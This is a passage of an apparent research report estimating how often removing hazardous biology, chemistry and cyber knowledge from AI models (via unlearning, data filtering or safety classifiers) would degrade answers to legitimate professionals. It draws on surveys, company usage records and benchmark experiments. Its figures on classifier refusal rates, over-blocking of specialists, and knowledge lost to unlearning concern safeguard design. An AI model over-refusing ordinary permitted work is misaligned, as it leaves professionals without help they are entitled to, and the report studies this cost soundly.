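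ISC2 does not seem to have published a newer adoption rate than the 28% from 2025, which its full 2026 report still quotes. In May 2026, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 professionals who already used AI in their jobs, so the results cannot show how many professionals do not use it. Among these users, 48% spent less time than a year earlier on tasks that did not involve AI.

### Use outside official workflows

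Two 2026 surveys by the SANS Institute, a company that sells security training, suggest that the ISC2 figures miss much individual use. One covers security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. It drew 444 responses, and analysts in these centres were the largest group (SANS, 2026). *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Most of the users worked with AI individually, without organisational rules or consistent checks on the results.

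The 36% is more comparable to ISC2's 28%. The other 43 percentage points are people or teams who use AI in a less organised way, and ISC2's question would exclude many of them. However, "machine-learning tools" include programs that flag unusual network traffic, which security teams used long before AI assistants existed. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the same survey, *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, reports that 38% use vendors' tools without customising them. Some of these tools probably have no chat function.

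The second SANS survey asked about generative AI separately. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 80% of organisations used it for security tasks, 41% under a strict policy and 39% informally with no policy. Another 13% wanted to use it but had not started. The share actively using AI of any kind in security rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026.

These rates are too high for the profession as a whole, because all 536 respondents worked for organisations that were implementing AI or planning to. (Even so, 4% had no plans to use it for security, presumably because the screening question covered AI in general.) In ISC2's main study, 31% of respondents were not using, testing or evaluating AI security tools. If SANS had excluded a group of that size, and nobody in it used generative AI, the 80% would fall to roughly 55%. The right figure is probably between 55% and 80%,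 since some organisations without AI security tools use AI for other purposes and would have passed the screening.

Commercial interests could also raise the reported level of AI use. According to SANS, 14 companies sponsored the AI survey, including Google and Microsoft, which sell AI assistants, and several companies that sell security software. The organisers and sponsors all benefit if security teams believe that their competitors have adopted AI and that their staff need training, though sponsorship doesn't make the answers false.

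ISACA, another membership organisation that sells certifications, surveyed more than 3,800 professionals for its *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025). The top uses of AI in security operations were threat detection (32%), endpoint security, meaning the protection of laptops and other devices (30%), and routine tasks (28%). *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 37% of organisations used AI to automate threat detection and response in 2026, eight points more than a year earlier. That implies 29% in 2025, which matches the European figure in ISACA's *Budgets Staffing and Skills Fail to Keep Pace With Rising Cyber Threats*, not the worldwide 32%. The 2026 result therefore probably covers only European respondents, and comparing it with the worldwide figure would understate the growth.

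A separate ISACA poll, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), comes closer to measuring everyday use of AI assistants, but its respondents include auditors and privacy staff as well as security professionals. They most often used AI to increase productivity and to create written content (62% each). The poll's headline figure, that 90% believe employees in their organisation use AI, is little help in estimating how many people use it, because one user in a company of thousands is enough to make the belief correct.

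Two further surveys measure adoption by organisations. SANS found that 45% used AI in threat intelligence (the study of attackers and their methods), mainly to summarise data and write reports. KPMG, which sells security consulting, found that 24% had fully integrated AI into their security programmes and 53% had partly integrated it.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result | What the organiser sells to this group |
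|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, May 2025 | 436 security professionals | Team has integrated AI security tools | 30% | Certifications, training |
| ISC2, Jul–Aug 2025 | 16,029 people responsible for security | Team has integrated AI security tools | 28% | Certifications, training |
| ISACA, 2025 | Over 3,800 security professionals | AI used for threat detection | 32% | Certifications, training |
| ISACA, cited by Mascellino, 2026 | Probably European professionals | Organisation automates threat detection and response with AI | 37% | Certifications, training |
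| ISACA poll, 2026 | Over 3,400 audit, governance, privacy and security staff | AI used to create written content | 62% | Certifications, training |
| Crowley, 2026 | 444 people in security operations | Any AI or machine learning; in a defined workflow | 79%; 36% | Training; sponsors sell security products |
| Bromiley, 2026 | 536 people whose organisations use or plan to use AI | Any AI in security; generative AI for security tasks | 78%; 80% | Training; sponsors sell AI and security products |
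| SANS, 2026 | Organisations with threat-intelligence work | AI in that work | 45% | Training |
| KPMG | Organisations | AI fully integrated; partly | 24%; 53% | Consulting |

The figures in the table are more consistent than they look, because the higher ones count any use of AI and the lower ones count only established use. KPMG's two categories add up to 77%, almost the same as the 78% and 79% in the SANS surveys. Among the AI users in Bromiley's survey, 45% described their deployment as mature, mission-critical or fully autonomous, which is about 35% of all respondents and close to Crowley's 36%. About a third of security teams therefore seem to have AI built into routine work, while more than three-quarters use it in some form. Both shares would be lower if the samples included more organisations with no interest in AI.

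### A weekly rate for security staff

None of these figures measures the share of individuals who use an assistant at least weekly, which the formula requires, so they can only set rough limits on it. Updating ISC2's 28% from 2025 is one way to get a low estimate. If integration has grown as fast as ISACA's figure for automated threat detection (from 29% to 37%), it is now about 36%. If it has grown as fast as active use in the SANS survey (from 50% to 78%), it is about 44%. The adjusted SANS figure for generative AI, 55% to 80%, gives a higher estimate, but some members of a team that uses generative AI may rarely use it themselves.

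A reasonable value of u for security staff is therefore 60%, slightly higher than the 50% for researchers, with a plausible range of 40% to 80%. Security staff work with software all day, and many write code, so they are unlikely to use assistants much less than scientists do. Confidentiality may limit some people's use, particularly in government and banking, although a ban could also make people less willing to admit using an assistant in a survey.

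As with scientists, a developer that offered its full model only through employers would miss many users. In the 39% of organisations where staff use generative AI without a policy, their accounts may be personal and not linked to their jobs.

Security staff use a wider range of AI tools than scientists do. In Bromiley's survey, 53% of organisations used Microsoft Copilot for security, 42% ChatGPT, 34% their own custom models and 32% open-source AI tools. If one developer removed cyber knowledge from its models, this would probably affect a smaller share of questions than removing biology knowledge would, since many security teams already have another model available. But they would have to notice that the first model's answers had become worse before switching.

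Security staff could easily mistake the effect of removal for an ordinary error, because they already receive many wrong answers from AI tools. About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction in the previous 12 months, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. ISC2's 2026 survey found that 24% of AI users often had to act on security output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it.

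### What security staff ask about

Bromiley also asked which security tasks teams used generative AI for.

| Task | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Analysing logs | 56% |
| Explaining threats | 51% |
| Writing code | 50% |
| Creating training materials | 48% |
| Writing security policies | 42% |
| Writing incident reports | 40% |
| Threat hunting (searching a network for intruders that automatic tools have missed) | 23% |

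Removing cyber knowledge from a model would affect these tasks very differently. A model needs no knowledge of attack techniques to write a password policy. When an analyst pastes in a log, the prompt contains the evidence, but the model still has to recognise that a pattern of commands is, for example, an attempt to steal passwords. Explaining a threat depends most directly on knowledge that a developer might remove. Half of these teams use generative AI to explain threats, so a broad removal of cyber knowledge could affect defenders who never attack a system.

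Bromiley reports that 61% of practitioners used AI in red teaming, up from 33% in 2025. A red team imitates real attackers to test an organisation's defences, so its members need much the same knowledge as penetration testers. The most common benefit, named by 61%, was help turning findings into a list of repairs, and 52% named more realistic simulations. Writing up repairs requires understanding the flaw but not necessarily a working attack, so removing knowledge of attacks from AI models would not affect the two uses equally.

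The 61% figure is weak evidence about penetration testers. Offensive specialists make up roughly 2% to 5% of the security workforce, according to the role surveys and job postings described earlier. If the SANS sample was similar, only about 11 to 27 of its 536 respondents did such work as their main job. Most answers would then have come from managers, analysts and architects describing what colleagues or contractors did. If SANS asked the question the same way both times, the near-doubling in one year is more informative than the 61% itself.

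Independent researchers who report flaws for bug bounties barely appear in these samples. In ISC2's main study, for instance, only 2% of respondents worked alone. Surveys by HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug-bounty platforms, are a better source on this group. But both companies sell their researchers' work to businesses, so they have a reason to present those researchers as skilled users of the latest tools. The researchers who spend the most time on a platform are also the most likely to see and answer its survey, so any adoption rate it reports would mainly describe them.

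### What job advertisements can show

Job advertisements give indirect evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% in the same months a year earlier. The figures come from the AI Workforce Consortium, which used data from the recruitment firms Cornerstone and Indeed. Cisco founded the consortium with Google, Microsoft and others, and several of its members sell AI or security products to these employers.

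The doubling shows that employers' demand for AI skills is growing fast, but the 28.5% figure does not measure how many workers use AI assistants, because an advertisement can ask for AI skills that have little to do with using one. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) lists the five skills that recur most often in these postings: Python programming, writing prompts and supplying context, securing AI systems, coordinating AI agents, and running machine-learning systems. Only the second is mainly about using a model. An advertisement for someone to protect a bank's chatbot from attack would count, even if the person hired seldom used an assistant for work.

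The count would also leave out many users. Employers rarely list skills they take for granted, such as searching the web, and may come to treat using AI assistants the same way. If they did, the share of job postings that mention AI could fall while use continued to rise.

Postings also describe vacancies, not the existing workforce. If employers advertised a tenth of all security jobs in those six months, postings that required AI skills would represent less than 3% of all security jobs. The share can also change because employers advertise different kinds of jobs, even if the way people work stays the same. Markovic reports that postings with senior titles grew by 65%, but they made up only 6.7% of the total, so their growth explains little of the doubling.

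### Substitutes for chemical-safety staff

The surveys of security staff don't cover process-safety engineers, hazardous-materials responders or industrial hygienists, who measure and limit workers' exposure to harmful substances. The surveys of researchers mostly leave them out too. A professional body's poll of how often its members use an AI assistant would be better evidence than any of the substitutes below, even with a low response rate.

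Surveys of employees in general are one possible substitute. ISC2 cites one from 2025 by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. At least 66% had used AI if that is a share of all employees, but the figure gives no adoption rate if it is a share of those who already used AI. Either way, it does not show how often people used an assistant.

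A general survey also includes too few safety staff to estimate their AI use. The United States has about 193,000 occupational health and safety specialists, technicians and engineers, or roughly one in 800 workers. A survey of 20,000 workers would include about 25 of them, so estimates for this group would have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. Only a few of the 25 would deal with toxic or explosive chemicals.

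Using the average for all employees instead creates a different error, because AI use depends heavily on the kind of work. Suppose 50% of office workers and 10% of manual workers use an assistant weekly, and the workforce is evenly divided between them. The average is then 30%. Within "health and safety" jobs, the rate would probably be closer to 50% for process-safety engineers who spend most of the week on calculations and reports, and might be closer to 10% for safety technicians who inspect building sites.

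Corporate researchers are a closer match for process-safety engineers, who often have similar degrees and work for the same chemical companies. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, about two-thirds of corporate researchers had used AI for work at least once, so fewer must have used it weekly. Hazardous-materials responders differ more from researchers. Many work for fire services, and at a spill they need an answer they can trust within minutes, so they are more likely to use an assistant for training and planning than during an emergency. The low rate among public-sector security teams (16% in ISC2's May 2025 survey) suggests that public employers are slow to introduce AI tools, but it is weak evidence of how much firefighters use AI on their own phones.

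A rough guess, based on little evidence, is that 35% of chemical-safety staff use AI assistants weekly, with a range of 15% to 60%. The upper end is more plausible for process-safety engineers and the lower end for responders and site inspectors. This fourfold range is wider than those for researchers and security staff, but narrower than the uncertainty about how many chemical-safety specialists there are worldwide.

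## What AI companies' usage records show

Unlike surveys of whether people use AI, AI companies' usage records show what users asked for. They are the best available source for q, the number of questions per user per week, and could in principle also supply h, the share of questions in a removal category. Their main weakness is that, although a company can analyse every conversation in detail, it usually doesn't know the user's occupation.

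### How companies sort conversations

Companies protect users' privacy by having software sort the conversations. Anthropic (2026) does this for the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use its assistant Claude. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the user wanted help with work, education or something personal. The software also matches each conversation to a task from a catalogue of occupations, and Anthropic counts the conversation under the occupation that typically involves that task.

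A question about how to tell two bacteria apart with a stain would therefore probably count as microbiology, although it could come from a student revising for an exam. Students ask enough of the questions to affect the results. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, according to PPC Land, partly because universities in several large countries were on holiday. The drop was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and 5 points elsewhere. The number of questions typical of microbiologists probably also changes with the academic calendar, without any change in the number of working microbiologists.

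Usage records also often miss specialists who ask for help outside their specialty. When a microbiologist who develops gene therapies asks for help with a Python script, her conversation counts as computing. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) compared the tasks in Claude sessions with the jobs users reported in a survey. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other things.

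That survey offers a better method because Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage, sampling up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. The same method could show how often microbiologists ask about pathogens, but it would need a far larger or more targeted sample. If microbiologists were as common among the respondents as among American workers, the survey would have included about one.

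OpenAI used a similar system to study how scientists use ChatGPT. Automatic tools sorted their messages by research activity, and the researchers saw only the labels (智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026). This protects unpublished research, but critics in 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026) point out that it also meant nobody could check the labels by hand.

### The shares of science and computing

Computing is the largest category in Anthropic's records. Scientific tasks rose from 6% of Claude use at the start of 2025 to just over 7% in August, while software development made up more than a third, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. The scientific category combines the life, physical and social sciences, so it includes questions typical of economists and psychologists as well as virologists.

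For the March 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from 5 to 12 February. Coding was still the most common use of Claude.ai, at 35%, according to The Decoder. In the June edition, computing and mathematical occupations have a share of roughly 30%, though they employ only 4% of American workers. The June edition appears to be the latest, since Anthropic last updated the index's public dashboard on 26 June 2026.

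Neither share measures how much of this use concerns attack techniques. Most programming is unrelated to security, and a penetration tester who asks for a script to sort scan results may look like any other programmer.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study often cited for its ranking of occupations, analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, from January to September 2024. It matched each conversation to general work activities, such as gathering information, and scored occupations by how well Copilot's uses fitted the activities in each job. Interpreters and translators scored highest. The score measures how useful Copilot might be for an occupation's work, regardless of who used it, so a high score for microbiologists would not mean that many microbiologists used Copilot.

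Google's records also do not separate biology from other subjects. Codreanu and colleagues mapped 15 million interactions with the Gemini assistant to a list of scientific tasks and found that people used it mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, which fits the survey results.

### Professionals among 1.2 billion users

Even a very accurate classifier would have trouble identifying the relevant professionals, because they are such a small share of all users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The table shows what share of them each group would make up if every member used ChatGPT.

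| Group | People worldwide | Maximum share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Security workers, by ISC2's estimate | 5.5 million | 0.46% |
| Life scientists | 3 million | 0.25% |
| Security workers in attack-related jobs | 500,000–1.1 million | 0.04–0.09% |
| People who work mainly on microbes | 230,000–350,000 | 0.02–0.03% |
| People who handle agents on the US list | 19,000–89,000 | 0.002–0.007% |

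If a classifier wrongly labelled one in a thousand other users as a microbiologist, it would add 1.2 million people to the count, three to five times the number who really work mainly on microbes. So a company that wants to know how its models serve this group has to ask users about their work or verify it.

The small shares also mean that a company's overall statistics would hardly change if removal made its model useless to microbiologists. If every microbiologist stopped using ChatGPT, its weekly users would fall by at most 0.03%.

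### Questions per user per week

The broadest estimate of q covers all users and all subjects. By mid-2025, 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. That is an average of about 26 messages per user per week. Work accounted for 27% of use, or about 7 of those messages. The study behind these figures drew on 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes it as the largest study of consumer use up to then.

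An average of 7 work messages a week is too low for professionals, because it includes students, retired people and others who never use ChatGPT for a job. For part of the study, OpenAI linked some users to outside employment data. Among those in computing and mathematical occupations, 57% of messages were about work, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If they send an average number of messages overall, about 15 a week are for work. This is the closest available figure for security staff, who belong to the same broad occupational group.

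OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in the hard sciences and mathematics, sent by about 1.3 million users, or about 6.5 messages per user. OpenAI counts a message as advanced if it is oriented towards research and a competent answer requires graduate-level or research-level expertise. A hospital microbiologist's routine question about disinfectants would probably not count, even if her work depended on the answer.

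The same users sent about 3.5 times as many messages as the baseline, or about 90 a week if the baseline is the average user's 26. Only 7% of their messages were on advanced topics. The group is skewed towards heavy users, because the more messages someone sends in a week, the more likely it is that at least one is advanced. They also sent 9 requests a week for an overview of a subject, compared with 1.5 for typical users, and removal could affect such requests more than it affects editing.

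The 1.3 million users are few compared with the number of scientists. If half of the world's roughly 18 million researchers use an AI assistant weekly, and 71% of those mainly use ChatGPT, as in Elsevier's survey, about 6 million researchers use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's total excludes the social sciences and humanities but includes engineers and students. Many scientists who use ChatGPT in a given week therefore probably send nothing that OpenAI would classify as advanced. OpenAI was still giving the same two figures in July 2026, and they may understate current use, since the weekly number of advanced messages had grown by 47% during 2025.

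The study by Liao and colleagues covers more than 580,000 scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's free plan for academics, or about 319 each. OpenAI launched the plan in July 2026 and the paper is dated 6 November, so the messages span at most about 18 weeks if they were all sent after the launch. That is at least 17 scientific messages per person per week, or about 40 if the study covered only eight weeks. These scientists probably use AI more than their colleagues, because they had applied for a plan that gave them better models at no cost.

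| Users | Messages counted | Calculation | Per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, mid-2025 | All | 18 billion ÷ 700 million | 26 |
| Everyone, mid-2025 | Work | 26 × 27% | 7 |
| Computing workers | Work | 26 × 57% | 15 |
| Users with advanced science questions | Advanced science | 8.4 million ÷ 1.3 million | 6.5 |
| The same users | All | 26 × 3.5 | 90 |
| Scientists on OpenAI's free plan | Science | 319 ÷ 18 weeks at most | At least 17 |

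A reasonable value of q is 20 work questions a week for each weekly user, with a plausible range of 7 to 50. The lower end is the average user's number of work messages. The upper end assumes 90 messages a week, 57% of them for work. The evidence is too limited to justify different values for biologists, chemists and security staff.

Some messages follow up on an earlier question rather than ask a new one. Liao and colleagues found that after about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to have something clarified, checked or revised. If each follow-up was a single message, every four messages would represent three separate questions. Counting each message as a question would then overstate q by a third, which is small compared with the sevenfold range.

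### What scientists ask for

Two studies from November 2026 give very different figures for scientists' use of AI to develop ideas. According to 智东西, 68% of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT for this. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), 4.2% of sessions in the chat and Cowork products were for developing ideas, compared with 2.1% in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

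The two results are compatible because the first counts people and the second counts sessions. OpenAI included anyone who had sent at least three messages about research ideas during the study. A scientist who sent three such messages out of 319 would count towards the 68%, even though those messages made up less than 1% of her use. Similarly, most virologists may occasionally ask a hazardous question that falls in a removal category, even if such questions are a tiny share of what virologists ask.

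Anthropic also compared its sessions with estimates of how researchers spend their time.

| Research task | Share of researchers' time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data gathering includes laboratory work, where most questions about growing or handling a pathogen would arise. Data gathering takes up more than a quarter of researchers' time but only about an eighth of their AI sessions, partly because an assistant can't do physical work. This small share and the predominance of reading and writing in OpenAI's study both suggest that h is low for most scientists, although neither study appears to report how many questions concerned pathogens or toxic chemicals.

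### Flag rates

Flag rates come closer to measuring h, because they depend on the subject of a request, not just the kind of task. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags.

The best-known published refusal rates are for Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude. That is about 19 conversations, too few for a precise estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a later version, or one request in 2,000. No comparable figures seem to be public for cyber classifiers. Their rates could well be higher, since defenders and attackers use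 many of the same tools.

Even if only 0.05% of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages in mid-2025 had been flagged, that would have been 9 million messages a week, more than all the advanced science messages that OpenAI counted.

A classifier can stop a small share of all conversations but a large share of those from one profession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it stops 0.05% of an assistant's 10 million weekly conversations, or 5,000. If people who work on dangerous pathogens have 2,000 of the 10 million conversations and a tenth of the stopped ones, the classifier stops 500 of their conversations, or 25%.

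| | Conversations | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen specialists | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 9,998,000 | 4,500 | 0.045% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |

The specialists' rate is 500 times the overall rate, but the company would see little sign of this in its overall figure. If the classifier stopped flagging specialists, the overall rate would fall only from 0.05% to 0.045%. Even a 100% rate for specialists would be consistent with the overall rate, because the classifier could have flagged all 2,000 of their conversations and 3,000 of everyone else's.

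Flag rates are also an imperfect substitute for h, even when a company reports them by profession. A classifier can flag a request for help turning a virus into a weapon but let through a general question about the same virus. Data filtering removes whole documents, so it may affect answers to general questions that no classifier would flag. Flags also include requests from people with harmful intentions, which do not count as legitimate.

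### Access programmes for vetted users

Programmes that give approved specialists fewer restrictions could provide a more direct count of people who need dual-use knowledge. In April 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. If "thousands" meant 5,000 people, they would be at most 1% of the 500,000 to 1.1 million people in attack-related jobs.

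Enrolment is a poor measure of need. It depends on how many people have heard of the programme and how many applications the company can process, and an approved team may include one specialist or fifty. The number of applications, including rejected ones, would be more useful, but companies do not seem to publish it. No comparable enrolment figures for biologists appear to be public.

OpenAI's free plan for academics is much larger. It had 20,000 members in 33 countries by November 2026, according to 智东西, and OpenAI planned to admit up to 150,000 more. The first 50,000 eligible applicants in the new round could each bring two collaborators. The plan shows that a company can admit tens of thousands of academics, but eligibility does not depend on whether they work with pathogens or have a good reason to ask about them.

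### Missing business traffic and the effect of agents

Most published records leave out a large part of professional use.

| Records | Period | Sample | Use left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Economic Index, March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million conversations | Claude through other companies' platforms |
| Anthropic, research sessions | 2 August–30 September 2026 | 207,049 sessions | Business plans |
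| OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) | July 2024–September 2026 | A sample of messages | Business accounts and the coding agent Codex |
| Liao and colleagues | 2026 | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | Scientists outside the free plan |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | January–September 2024 | 200,000 conversations | Copilot in workplace software |

OpenAI acknowledges that its Signals data probably under-represent business and technical use. This matters most for security staff and corporate chemists, whose employers may pay for their accounts. A penetration tester who used only his company's account and a coding agent would not appear in the data, however heavily he used them.

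Companies also choose which results to publish. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a handful of AI developers hold most of the data and often analyse it to answer their own questions instead of other researchers'. Public collections of conversations are an alternative, but they lean towards casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and the company collected the data. Researchers could use the same arrangement to study how often questions from verified biologists fall in a removal category, without any individual conversation having to leave the company.

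Agents make questions harder to count. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session for the same purpose contained one human prompt. If we counted prompts, the Claude Code user would appear to use AI much less than the chat user, although both got an article. If we counted calls to the model, the Claude Code user could appear to use it much more, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times to complete one request. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so the choice of unit can change q greatly.

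For the formula, the best unit is the request that a person makes, since that is the task that succeeds or fails. But a request to an agent has more opportunities to run into a hazardous topic. Suppose a penetration tester asks an agent to test a client's website, the agent makes 200 calls to the model, and each call has a 0.05% chance of being one that a classifier stops. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one call fails is

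1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

In practice the calls are not independent, because a task that involves one attack technique often involves several. But a rate that looks negligible for single calls can still interrupt about one agent task in ten. After removal, the agent might instead continue with a wrong answer from one of the 200 steps, and the tester would see only the final report.

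## How many legitimate questions removal could affect

The only factor still without a value is d, the share of questions in a removal category that a model answers materially worse after removal. Nobody seems to have measured d on professionals' own questions. Researchers have instead compared models with and without removal on the same exams, which shows how much knowledge a model loses and how far the loss spreads into harmless subjects.

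### What models lost on harmless questions

Most of these experiments test for side effects with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including college biology, virology and computer security. They test for hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark. Its current version has about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

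Two of the experiments tested unlearning. In 2024, Li and colleagues made Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), Lee, Han and Yun applied the RMU method to Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. They tried many settings and kept the one that best combined removing hazardous knowledge with preserving virology. They also asked the questions without answer options and had another model grade the replies.

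To test filtering, researchers have to train models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared the strict filter with a milder one that added the classifier in the final training stage. Chen and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so the filtered model did not have less text to learn from.

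| Experiment | Documents removed | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, unlearning | None | Biology 76.3% → 30.9%; cyber 45.8% → 29.2% | College biology 88.2% → 81.9%; virology 56.6% → 27.7%; computer security 84% → 46% |
| Lee and colleagues, RMU, no answer options | None | Biology 42.7% → 8.4% | Virology 34.3% → 24.7% |
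| O'Brien and colleagues, strict filter | 8.42% in the main stage, 9.36% in the final one | Biology 43.0% → 35.4% | All MMLU subjects 44.9% → 43.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, milder filter | 8.42% in the main stage, 4.96% in the final one | Biology 43.0% → 34.0% | All MMLU subjects 44.9% → 44.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | All WMDP subjects 33.7% → 30.8% | No significant drop in biology and chemistry, code or prose |

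On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing is right about 25% of the time. A fairer measure of the loss is therefore

share of knowledge lost = (before − after) ÷ (before − 25%).

By this measure, Yi-34B lost 91% of its knowledge of virology, 64% of its knowledge of computer security and 10% of its knowledge of college biology. Its average score over all 57 subjects fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, a loss of 8% by the same measure. A developer who looked only at the average would think unlearning had done little damage, although the model had become almost useless for a virology exam.

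The loss spread to virology partly because Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles, which contain little virology, as examples of text to keep. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but the method worked better when the text to keep was very different from the text to remove. The spread also depends on the subject. When they used the same method to remove law from a smaller model, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics barely affected mathematics.

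Lee and colleagues found a smaller loss in virology, where their RMU model lost 28% of its correct answers, compared with 80% on hazardous biology. Careful tuning can therefore partly protect neighbouring subjects, but the choice of method also matters. After unlearning with another method, NPO, the model answered only 5.4% of the virology questions correctly. Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for ordinary virology and hazardous biology questions. About 43% of the virology questions fell within the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones, so a method that works on activations has trouble separating them.

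Filtering seems to do less damage to general knowledge. The 1.7-point drop under the strict filter may be due to chance, since the milder filter raised the score on an unrelated reading test by 7 points. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology, because those exams overlap with the hazardous questions. Leaving them out makes sense for testing whether a filter spares unrelated knowledge, but it means the results don't show how much a virologist would lose.

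Judging by the blocklist, removal could affect many legitimate questions. When O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on labelled documents, only 44% of those it flagged were about the target topics. Some of the errors are harmless to science, such as flagging an article about a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short. But the 6,178 listed terms include Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA, and a common liquid for growing cells. The strict filter discards any document that contains two listed terms, so it probably discards many ordinary laboratory protocols.

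Chen and colleagues avoided measurable side effects with a more lenient threshold, but they also removed less, and their filtered model lost only about a third of its hazardous knowledge. Theirs is the only one of these experiments that tried to remove chemical knowledge. Li and colleagues did not target chemistry, yet Yi-34B's score on hazardous chemistry fell from 54.4% to 50.2%, a loss of 14% when measured above the 25% expected from guessing.

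Two studies of other subjects also suggest that filtering mainly affects the targeted subject and those closest to it. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable loss in biology after filtering out medicine, although they counted virology as part of medicine. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the protein model ESM3-open, whose developers left many viral proteins out of its training data, became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins.

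### Why exams are a weak stand-in for professional questions

The answer options in a multiple-choice test can give away the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the hazardous biology questions. Three models also answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The table's biology scores for these filters exclude those 405. When O'Brien and colleagues also removed the options from the prompt, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, no better than guessing. With options, the same filtered model appeared to keep more than half of its hazardous knowledge. Professionals don't supply four possible answers when they ask an assistant a question, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how much help they would lose.

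Rathi and Radford tested their filtered models on medicine in both formats. On multiple-choice exams, the models scored about as well as guessing. In free answers to common health questions, the models whose training data was filtered token by token were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and their answers were much less coherent and relevant.

Professional questions also differ from exam questions in content. An exam might ask which family a virus belongs to, which many textbooks explain. The microbiologist who develops gene therapies might ask why her latest batch of viral vectors enters fewer cells than the previous one. Perhaps only a few specialised papers discuss this, and a filter can remove all of them while leaving the textbooks. But she would probably paste in her protocol and measurements, which would give the model some information to reason from. Exams also grade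 each answer as right or wrong, whereas an answer to her question could become worse by omitting one important cause.

The tested models were also weak. The original Qwen2.5-14B answered only about a third of the open virology questions correctly, which limited how much knowledge it could lose. Current assistants know far more, so they could lose more. Filtering may also have a larger effect on them, because Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as models grew. For their largest model, filtering whole documents had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute about 30-fold, and filtering individual tokens had the same effect as a 7,000-fold cut.

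The only direct evidence here on cybersecurity comes from unlearning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit knowledge of hacking without harming defence, since the two are closely linked. It also notes that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to apply any of these results to a commercial model.

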